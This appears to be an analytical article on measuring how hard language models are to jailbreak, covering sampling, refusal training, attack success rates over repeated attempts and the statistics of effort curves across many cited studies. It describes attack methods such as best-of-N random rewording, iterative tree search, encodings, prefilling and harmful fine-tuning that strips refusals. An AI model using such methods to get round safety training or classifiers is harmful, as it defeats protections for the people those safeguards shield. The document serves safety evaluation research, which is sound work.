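# What the attempts needed to jailbreak a language model reveal about the depth of its safety training

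## Refusal training, jailbreak attempts and three meanings of depth

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or a plan for a fraud. A jailbreak is any method of getting the harmful answer anyway. Some harmful requests get an answer on the first try, others only after thousands of tries, and many never do within the testers' limit on tries. Some researchers attribute the quick successes to "shallow" safety training. Whether they are right depends on how a model produces text, what testers count as a try, and what "shallow" means, since the word has at least three senses in this literature.

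### Why a model can refuse once and answer the next time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a response, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a small example. After the words "The dog chased", the candidates "cat", "ball" and "car" have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The standard conversion, the softmax function, gives a token with score zᵢ the probability

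exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model chooses. At T = 1, "cat" has a probability of 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "cat" to about 86%, and raising it to 2 lowers "cat" to about 50%. Under greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, the model always takes the likeliest token. When it samples instead, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it can pick any of the others, because each keeps some positive probability.

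The same arithmetic applies to the first word of a reply to a harmful request. Suppose only two first words are possible, one that begins a refusal, with a probability of 99%, and one that begins an answer, with 1%. At a temperature of 2, the odds of 99 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 10 to 1, and the model begins an answer about 9% of the time. Real vocabularies are far larger, but experiments show the same tendency. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) identified the prompts that seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten samples for each at a temperature of 2. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

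Models also change their answers at ordinary temperatures, not only at one as high as 2. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Each response was labelled as refusal, partial help or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the twenty responses did not all receive the same label. Even at temperature zero, the label changed for between 5% and 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels. Instability varied widely by type of request. Nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's threshold, compared with none of the fifteen requests about self-harm.

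### How refusal training works

Refusal training comes after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It usually starts with supervised examples. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary prompts and answers, and adjust the model to raise the probability of each token of the target response, given the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making refusals about 5% of the examples is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

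Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a model from the chip company Nvidia, describes two kinds of safety pairs. For a harmful prompt, the better response is safe and the worse one is harmful. For a harmless prompt, the worse response is a needless refusal. Developers can train a language model directly on these pairs or, as Nvidia did, use them to build a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

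In OLMo 3, a model whose developers released the intermediate versions, supervised training greatly reduced the share of unsafe answers, and the later stages reversed part of that reduction. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured this share at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the instruction-following version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time before any of these stages and 3.0% after supervised training. The rate rose after preference training and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, the corresponding figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%.

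Some developers no longer train mainly for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly harmful response receives a reward of zero, and a safe partial answer can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal. Testers therefore cannot count every response without a refusal as a failure of safety training.

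### Attempts, breaks and ASR@N

An attempt is one prompt sent to the model and one response received. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt as a chain of three parts: an attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge marks the response 1 or 0. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. An attempt is a break if the judge rates the response as actually harmful.

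That last condition can be misjudged in both directions. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, to the older model Llama 2. All 50 requests succeeded when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but half did when a language-model judge also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The opposite mistake is to trust a refusal at the start of a response. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of responses from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 that five judge models had unanimously rated harmful. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the material.

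The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests broken at least once in N attempts. Take ten requests with three attempts each:

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | break | break | break |
| 2 | break | no | no |
| 3 | no | break | no |
| 4 | no | no | break |
| 5 to 10 | no | no | no |

Two of the ten requests broke on the first attempt, so ASR@1 is 20%. Request 3 brings ASR@2 to 30%, and request 4 brings ASR@3 to 40%. Request 1 broke on every attempt but counts only once. Its single-attempt probability (the chance that any one attempt breaks it) is probably much higher than request 4's, but both count equally toward ASR@3. Requests 5 to 10 are censored, meaning that testing stopped before they broke, so we know only that they need more than three attempts.

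Plotting 20%, 30% and 40% against one, two and three attempts gives an effort curve. The horizontal axis can also show attack steps, hours of work or money instead of attempts. The curve can rise even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of jailbreaking the model on a single attempt has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 90 independent attempts.

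Attackers produce their attempts in different ways, and what a curve measures depends on which way they use.

- In a best-of-N attack, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced, a program sends many independent random variations of one request until one breaks the model. The variations are superficial, such as changes in capitalisation.
- An iterative attack uses a second model, which reads the target's replies and rewrites the prompt in response. Tree-search versions pursue several lines of rewriting at once and drop the weak ones.
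- One-shot persuasion recasts the request once, for instance by appeal to authority, and makes no use of the target's reply.
- Static obfuscation applies a fixed disguise, such as an encoding, whatever the target does.

Franco ran four attacks against Anthropic's Opus 4.8: tree search, a simpler iterative attack, persuasion and static obfuscation. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 requests and persuasion on 3.0%, while static obfuscation succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 tries. These percentages are not ASR@1 in the sense above, because Franco counts a whole tree search on one request as one attempt, however many prompts the search sends.

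### Reach, coverage and durability

Reach is how far into a response, in tokens, refusal training still changes what the model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in Llama and Gemma models mostly changes the first few tokens, which they call "shallow safety alignment". They attribute this partly to how models are trained. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half of a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals seldom produces the harmful continuations that a reward model would penalise. Researchers test reach by prefilling, which means writing the start of the response themselves and having the model continue from it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) points out that refusals trained to survive a certain length of prefilled text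 fail again when the text is longer, so whether training is deep or shallow in this sense is a matter of degree.

A model could have long reach without the other two kinds of depth. It would break off and decline even after someone supplied the first two hundred words of a harmful answer. But if its refusal training covered only blunt requests in English, it could answer the same request in full, from the first word, when the request was recast as a question from a worried parent. A few steps of further training could also remove its refusals altogether.

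Coverage is the share of possible wordings of a harmful request that the model refuses. The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (2023), which named "mismatched generalization" as one of two reasons why safety training fails. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show such a gap in o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It refused a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance but fully answered a drier, more technical request for the same information.

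Refusing the plain version of a request is poor evidence of coverage. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that, across models, how often a model refused direct political requests was essentially unrelated to how well those refusals held up under adversarial paraphrase. A model could also have excellent coverage but little depth of any other kind. Suppose it refuses every paraphrase in every language, every time, but only because training fixed its opening words. An attacker who can prefill the first ten words of an answer would get the rest, and one who can train the model a little would remove the refusals. Someone who can only send prompts would never discover either weakness.

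Durability is how much further training it takes to undo refusals. It matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, and for services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. A model can have coverage without durability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that versions of Llama 3 that resisted a benchmark's jailbreaks had average attack success rates above 77% after fine-tuning attacks. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) stresses that the attacker sets the amount of training after the developer has chosen the defence, so a safeguard that withstands one amount of training may fail against more.

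Durability could also exist alone. A model might refuse only when a request contains one of a few dozen alarming words, so a synonym would defeat it, and its refusals might depend only on the opening tokens of its response. Those refusals could still survive thousands of steps of training on harmful examples.

Researchers use the same terms for these different properties. Latif and colleagues write that alignment can be shallow because later training can remove it, which concerns durability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "shallow alignment hypothesis" for another idea, that training after pretraining changes refusals more readily than it changes a model's knowledge and reasoning. Franco found that most successful iterative attacks succeed in their first steps, and concludes that "each model's deeper refusal behaviour is stable". "Deeper" there describes the refusal behaviour that remains after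 the easy successes, and does not refer to tokens or further training.

All four kinds of attack described above change the prompt and leave the model to write its response from the first token. Their effort curves therefore bear most directly on coverage, because they show how much rewording it took to find a prompt the model would answer. Sending the same prompt repeatedly is a narrower test of how reliably the model refuses one wording. The best-known hypothesis about shallow alignment concerns reach, so applying the curves to it requires an argument that connects coverage to reach.

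Qi and colleagues propose that if a short refusal at the start is all that blocks a harmful answer, random sampling will sometimes miss that opening, and nothing later in the response will stop the model. That may well happen, but a jailbreak that takes few attempts could also come from a wording the model was never likely to refuse. That would be a failure of coverage, and it would give little evidence about reach. Both kinds of failure can produce the same effort curve. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how likely the first token was to begin a refusal in the successful attempts, or whether a model trained to refuse later in its responses takes more attempts to jailbreak.

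## What the shape of an effort curve can show in theory

The effort curve for a set of requests is the average of the curves for the individual requests, and it can have a different shape from any of them.

### One request, many independent attempts

Suppose that every attempt on a request has the same chance p of producing a break, regardless of earlier attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one break is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and above 99.99% after 1,000.

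This curve flattens as it rises, even though the request never becomes harder to break. The hazard is the chance of a break at the next attempt, given none so far. The first break comes at attempt n with probability (1 − p)^(n−1) · p, and the attack reaches attempt n with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The hazard is the first probability divided by the second, which equals p at attempt 500 just as it does at attempt 1.

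Equally hard requests can also take very different numbers of attempts. If every request had p = 0.01, about a tenth would break within ten attempts and another tenth would survive 229. Similarly, *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* explains that people who all faced the same death rates at each age would still die at different ages. A wide spread of attempts is therefore no evidence that p varies from one request to another (heterogeneity).

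Best-of-N attacks change the wording at every attempt, so p is an average over all the wordings the attack might draw. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, points out that if the attacker takes only one response per wording, the curve depends on that average and not on the variation around it. For example, one request might get the harmful answer every time with 1% of wordings and never with the rest, while another gets it 1% of the time with every wording. The first request has a gap in coverage, while the second has a refusal that is slightly unreliable for all wordings, but their effort curves are identical. Taking ten responses to each of ten wordings would reveal the difference, because the chance of at least one break would be about 10% for the first request and 63% for the second.

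### Why the overall hazard falls when no request's hazard does

Now take 100,000 requests, of which 5% are easy, with p = 0.5, and 95% are hard, with p = 0.001. The expected numbers are as follows.

| Attempt | Easy requests left | Hard requests left | Breaks at this attempt | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 2,595 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 94,905 | 1,345 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1,250 | 94,810 | 720 | 0.75% |
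| 4 | 625 | 94,715 | 407 | 0.43% |
| 11 | 5 | 94,054 | 96 | 0.10% |

The overall hazard falls by a factor of 25 in ten attempts, although each request's p stays the same. Easy requests break early and leave the pool, so hard requests make up a growing share of those that remain. In this example, the mix of easy and hard requests alone produces a curve that jumps and then levels off, a shape that may suggest an attacker who gets through a thin outer layer of safety training and meets a solid one beneath.

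The same thing happens with any mixture. The hazard at each attempt is the average p of the requests still unbroken. Its drop from one attempt to the next equals the variance of p among those requests, divided by one minus their average p. In the example, the variance at the start is 0.0118, and dividing it by 0.974 gives the fall of 1.2 percentage points, from 2.6% to 1.4%. A variance cannot be negative, so when attempts are independent the overall hazard can never rise, and it stays level only if all the remaining requests have the same p.

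A population's average risk can fall even when no member's risk changes. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe a population in which 80% of members face a constant hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest a constant 0.01. The observed rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the higher-risk members drop out. They apply the idea to released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each person's risk might be falling, but the same pattern would appear if some were "reformed" and others "incorrigible", each with a constant risk.

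Another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples also applies to jailbreaks. Finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over the previous century. They explain that this could happen even if geologists were steadily getting better, because the easiest and largest fields tend to be found first. An attacker's improvement can be hidden in the same way. If the attacker in the table learns from each failure, so that every request's p grows by a fifth with each attempt, the hazards are 2.6%, 1.7% and 0.9%. They still fall, even though every remaining request is getting easier to break.

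In the other example, from medicine, doctors save more frail children, so more frail people reach old age, and death rates among the old can rise although nobody's care has got worse. Likewise, suppose a developer retrains the model in the table and halves p for the easy requests, from 0.5 to 0.25. The hazards over the first four attempts become 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.82% and 0.64%. From the third attempt on, they are higher than before the retraining, because more easy requests survive that long. The retraining made some requests harder and none easier, but anyone who compared only the later hazards would conclude that it had weakened the model.

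### The same numbers from identical requests

The hazard can fall even if all 100,000 requests are equally hard. Suppose an attacker works through the same list of ideas for each request, starting with the best. The best idea succeeds 2.6% of the time, the next 1.4%, the third 0.75%, and so on down the table. The hazards and the effort curve are then exactly the same as before. If the attacker makes only one series of attempts on each request and stops at the first success, testing more requests will not show whether the requests differ in difficulty or the attacker's ideas get worse.

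Demographers similarly disagree about why death rates rise more slowly at very old ages. *Decelerating Mortality Rates in Older Ages and its Prospects through Lee-Carter Approach* gives two possible explanations: the heterogeneity hypothesis, in which the frail die first, and the individual-risk hypothesis, in which the slowdown happens within each person. Jailbreak testers can try to tell which kind of explanation applies by attacking the same request again, but demographers can't repeat their observations this way because each person dies only once.

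In the mixed population, 96% of the requests that break at the first attempt are easy. If testers attacked those requests again from the beginning, about 48% would again break at the first attempt. If all requests were equally hard, only 2.6% would. The second run needs new wordings and random seeds. Otherwise a model that answers almost deterministically would repeat its earlier response, and the testers would learn only that a particular prompt works for a particular request.

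Testers could also shuffle the attacker's ideas separately for each request. Suppose the list has only the three ideas above. If the requests are equally hard, each position in the shuffled order has the same average success rate, 1.6%, and the hazard is nearly level. If the requests differ in difficulty and the ideas are equally good, shuffling changes nothing and the hazard falls as before. If both causes contribute to the fall, shuffling would remove only the part that came from the ordering.

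The ambiguity is more serious for some attacks than for others. A best-of-N attack draws its variations at random, so its early attempts are no better on average than its later ones. If the draws are also independent, a falling hazard must come from differences between requests. Vaupel and Yashin advise suspecting heterogeneity when the pattern observed in a population differs from the one expected from what is known about individuals. That advice applies here, because each request should in theory have a constant hazard. The ambiguity is much harder to resolve in iterative attacks and in attacks by human testers, who may well try their best ideas first. Shuffling the attempts doesn't help in an iterative attack, because each prompt depends on the reply to the one before, so repeated runs are a better test. A rising hazard would be more informative in these attacks, because differences between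 requests can only pull the hazard down, so a rise would mean that later attempts really were better.

Some statistical tools already used on jailbreaks deal with part of this problem. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker tries up to ten plans for a harmful task, and the hazard is defined as the chance that the next plan works after all earlier ones have failed. To compare languages, the paper uses a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis. The model gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard, of any shape, and estimates how much a change of language multiplies it. Differences in difficulty between goals are therefore not mistaken for an effect of language. But the method does not explain why a baseline falls, and each run stops at its first success.

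### When the curve follows a power law

With more than two kinds of request, the curve depends on the whole distribution of p. The possible shape researchers have studied most is the power law, in which the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is proportional to N^(−b) for some positive exponent b. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by the same factor, 10^(−b). When b = 0.4, the factor is 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4.

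A power law is puzzling at first, because each request's own chance of surviving, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially, which is far faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where it comes from. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt probabilities across requests. The average failure rate after N attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

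When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is tiny unless p is around 1/N or smaller. Only requests with p near zero still matter. If the density there is C·p^(b−1), for some constant C, then substituting u = Np turns the integral into

C·N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial that gives a fixed number for each b. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for repeated attempts at ordinary problems.

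Schaeffer and colleagues prove the implication in both directions. If the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the curve becomes a power law with exponent b at large N. The converse holds if the density is reasonably smooth near zero and no group of requests has p exactly equal to zero. They state the theorems for −log(ASR@N), which nearly equals the failure rate once most requests have broken (for example, 0.105 at a failure rate of 10%).

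The condition means that the share of requests with p below a cutoff shrinks by a factor of 10^b each time the cutoff drops by a factor of ten. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, a tenth of requests lie below 0.1 and a hundredth below 0.01, so b = 1. The failure rate is then exactly 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had p = 0.5 instead, the failure rate after nine attempts would be only 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues also work through a distribution whose smallest value is above zero, and its failure rate eventually falls exponentially. The failure rate also does so in the two-group example, where no request has p below 0.001.

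If one request in ten has p = 0, because no wording the attack could produce would ever get a harmful answer, the failure rate levels off at 10% instead of approaching zero as a power law would. Testing can hardly distinguish such a request from one with p = 0.000001, which has only a 1% chance of breaking in 10,000 attempts. The failure rate can also fall faster than a power law. Every real test set is finite, so if all of its requests can break, one of them is the hardest. Eventually only that request is likely to remain unbroken, and the average failure rate then falls exponentially, as that request's own rate does. Biroli argues that this may explain an exponential ending that others had taken for a change in the underlying law.

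A curve that looks like a power law over the tested range may not be one. Biroli assumes that p, a request's chance of being jailbroken in one attempt, is close to log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The density of requests then falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, and the curve's local exponent grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N, the number of attempts. This change can be hard to see over a modest range of N. Researchers disagree about which distribution real requests follow, and the answer affects any forecast beyond the number of attempts tested.

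### The Beta case

Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, which gives exact formulas at every N. The density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers. The average p, α/(α + β), is the hazard at the first attempt.

Each failure makes a low p more likely. A request with probability p survives n − 1 attempts with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and multiplying the original density by that factor gives the density among the survivors. The result is another Beta distribution, with the same α and with β increased by n − 1. Its average is the hazard at attempt n:

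α / (α + β + n − 1).

Multiplying the chances of failing at each attempt from 1 to N gives the share of requests still unbroken,

Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)],

which for large N is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

The exponent is α, as the theorem requires, because the Beta density behaves like p^(α−1) near zero.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The table compares what those values imply with what would happen if every request had a p equal to the average, 9.1%.

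| Attempts N | Hazard at attempt N | ASR@N, mixed requests | ASR@N, identical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.39% | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 89% | practically 100% |

Both sets look the same to a tester who makes one attempt per request. After 100 attempts per request, about a quarter of the mixed requests have still not been jailbroken, compared with almost none of the identical ones. Assuming that every request has the average p therefore overstates how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

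The Beta distribution is partly a convenient choice, but there is reason to expect similar behaviour from other starting distributions. Survival analysts often describe differences in risk with a gamma distribution, which keeps its form among survivors much as the Beta does. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* cites a proof that, in many models, other starting distributions of risk approach a gamma among survivors over time. By analogy, the late part of an effort curve may fit a Beta model well even if the full set of requests does not.

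A good fit would not solve the identification problem. Suppose all requests are identical and the attacker's nth idea works with probability 0.4/(3.4 + n). The hazards and the power law are then the same as in the Beta example.

### What the early part, the tail and the exponent measure

If attempts are independent, the height of the curve at one attempt is the average p, and the drop in hazard from the first attempt to the second shows how much p varies. Easy requests largely determine both figures. In the two-group example, cutting p for the hard requests from 0.001 to 0.00001 would lower ASR@1 only from 2.6% to 2.5%, but it would lower ASR@1,000 from 65% to 6%. A test with few attempts can therefore miss a large improvement, or an equally large deterioration, on 95% of the requests.

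The late part of the curve, or tail, measures how many requests have a very low chance p of breaking on each attempt. After 1,000 attempts, a request with p = 0.01 has almost certainly broken. One with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of remaining unbroken, and one with p = 0.0001 has a 90% chance. The remaining requests therefore mostly have p below a few in a thousand, but the height of the tail does not show how far below.

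The exponent describes how quickly requests become rarer as p approaches zero. A small exponent means that many requests are extremely hard, so ASR rises slowly with further attempts. If ASR@100 is 74% and a power law holds from there on, reaching 95% would take about 6,200 attempts with an exponent of 0.4, but only about 800 with an exponent of 0.8. Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign that risk grows rapidly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.

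The exponent is also a poor measure of overall safety. If retraining made every request ten times harder, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to reach the same point in the tail, but the exponent would not change. The exponent also depends on which requests the testers chose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may produce power laws partly because their designers deliberately include a range of difficulty. Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted parameters are specific to a particular set of requests, attacker, model and judge.

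None of these quantities measures reach. Suppose that, given the same request, one model begins a harmful answer in 1% of attempts and always finishes it, because its safety training has no effect after the opening words. Another begins one in 10% of attempts but breaks off nine times out of ten. Both have p = 0.01, the probability of beginning the answer multiplied by the probability of finishing it. If the two models' products match on every request, their effort curves are identical at every N, even if the separate probabilities differ. Separating those probabilities requires a test of what happens within the response. For example, a tester could prefill the opening of the answer. If each model continued as it does from an opening of its own, the first model, which has short reach, would complete the answer every time, and the second would do so only one time in ten.

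## Experiments with repeated independent attempts

Best-of-N experiments nearly meet the conditions these calculations assume, so a falling hazard in them reflects differences between requests. These differences are large in all the experiments. On the same model, one request may succeed within a few attempts while another still fails after 10,000. The experiments differ on the mathematical form of the curve, and the choice of judge can change their results severalfold.

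### The original best-of-N experiment

Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. For each attempt, they made new random changes to the request's letters and capitalization and sampled the model at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed every one it flagged. The reviewers counted a response as a jailbreak if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete.

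After 10,000 attempts, the attack had broken 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers sent each request to Claude once, without changes, only one of the 159 (0.6%) broke. With 100 attempts, 41% did. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of all eventual breaks came within the first 100 attempts, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems, and the shape of the curves is of more lasting interest.

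The early part of the published curves is probably somewhat too high. Each run stopped at its first success, and the researchers smoothed the curves by shuffling the recorded attempts many times and averaging the results. On average, shuffling moves a success at attempt 400 to about attempt 200.

Two further tests help to separate unreliable refusals from gaps in coverage. In the first, the researchers sent each request unaltered 500 times. On three leading models, 500 random variations succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 identical copies did, so wording mattered a great deal. In the second, they resent prompts that had already succeeded, and only about 20% produced a harmful response again. That rate is low for prompts known to work, but high compared with that of a fresh variation of a request that had needed hundreds of attempts. If all variations of a request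 were equally effective, a prompt that had worked once would do no better than a new one. The 20% average includes easy requests, so it doesn't establish how much wordings differ, but it suggests that a typical jailbreak needed both a favourable wording and a lucky sample from the model.

### The power law in the original data

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula

−log(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b),

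which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope b was similar for many models, while a varied widely. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text models, the formula predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Its errors had a pattern, however. For the models that ended with the highest success rates, the forecasts were consistently too low, and GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from the line in the attacker's favour.

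Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to check whether the requests had the spread of single-attempt success probabilities that a power law requires. As the theory predicts, each request's failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, and for most models the estimated probabilities were concentrated near zero in roughly the way a power law requires. The fitted distributions often also needed a low upper limit on the probability of success, such as 0.01 or 0.1. With a limit of 0.1, even the easiest request would fail to jailbreak the model in nine attempts out of ten.

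The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to every request succeeding within the allowed attempts, which left no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline. The judging may partly explain this result. Hughes and colleagues report a 94% success rate, not 100%, for a Llama model of this size, and say the Llama 3 curve plateaued because human reviewers rejected some apparent successes. A run that stopped on a false positive made no further attempts, so nobody knows whether or when that request would have succeeded.

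### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the later part of the curve from the early part. They make 100 attempts on each request, fit a Beta distribution to the numbers of successes, and take the exponent α from the fit. They then start from the measured ASR@100 and assume that the share of requests still unbroken is multiplied by 10^(−α) over the next tenfold increase in attempts.

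The researchers tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests in twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Its predictions of ASR@1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline assumes that each request's true probability of success equals its observed success rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break. The baseline is weak, but the comparison shows how much of the later risk comes from requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts.

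One of the attacks applied random character changes like those of Hughes and colleagues. Another used a language model trained to write adversarial additions to prompts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker succeeded on more requests at the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attacker on 75%, according to the HarmBench classifier. The trained attacker had a higher average chance of success per attempt (p), but its p was close to zero for more of the requests. So a request that is hard for one attack can be much easier for another.

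Nine of SABER's twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. One of the larger misses was for the random changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the predicted success rate was 89.4% and the actual rate was 92.6%. That difference of about three points means the method overestimated the number of requests that would remain unbroken by roughly 40%. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low. Both methods assume a constant exponent, and they would produce errors like these if the true exponent rose with the number of attempts.

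### Curves under added defences

Some curves do level off. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests, with and without defences around the model. They compared random character changes with a fixed encoding, which disguises the request identically every time, so that only the randomness of the system's own sampling distinguishes one attempt from the next. One defence instructs the model to assess the request before answering it. Another is a separate classifier that blocks prompts it considers harmful. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

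| Attack | Defence | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | None | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Random changes | Self-assessment | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Random changes | Classifier | 6% | 36% | 78% |
| Fixed encoding | None | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| Fixed encoding | Self-assessment | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Fixed encoding | Classifier | 26% | 53% | 58% |

With the fixed encoding, the classifier's curve is nearly flat after ten attempts. The classifier received the same prompt each time and gave the same result, so it blocked 40 of the 100 requests on every attempt. For those requests p was zero, however the model behind the classifier would have responded. Random changes gave the classifier a different prompt each time, so 93 requests got past it at least once. A deployed system's curve may therefore flatten because of a filter, in which case the flattening is not evidence about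 refusal training.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the fixed-encoding attack at temperature zero. Without a defence, the number of requests broken fell only from 96 to 83. The harmful answer was therefore the model's most likely response to most of the disguised prompts, which is a gap in the coverage of its safety training. With the self-assessment defence, the number fell from 59 to 16, so most of those breaks depended on random sampling.

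Many requests never broke in 100 attempts under the self-assessment defence. To extend the curves for this defence, Zhang and colleagues added a group of requests with p exactly zero, which the Beta distribution cannot represent on its own, but the fit failed. For the fixed encoding on Llama, it gave 55.3% at 100 attempts, compared with a measured 67.0%, and its prediction for 1,000 attempts was lower than what the attack had already achieved at 100. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single Beta distribution could not match the results because some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. They draw no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They also used a cruder fitting method than Feng and colleagues, so the failure is not a direct test of SABER. It also does not establish that the unbroken requests were impossible to break.

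### The dispute over the law

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a sufficiently strong attack changes the law itself. They sampled models repeatedly, either with the plain request or with adversarial text added to it. Without added text, or when the text had little effect, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts fell roughly as

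C·k^(−ν),

which is a power law. With strong adversarial text, it fell as

C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk).

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of breaking, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, a minimum of 1% per attempt gives μ ≈ 0.01, so the exponential factor has little effect at ten attempts but cuts the share of unbroken requests by nearly two thirds at 100. In a comparison by Halder and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from a power law under attack, while a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one. They conclude that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

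Biroli disputes this account, arguing that the early part of the curve was never a true power law and that the exponential part results from testing a limited number of requests.

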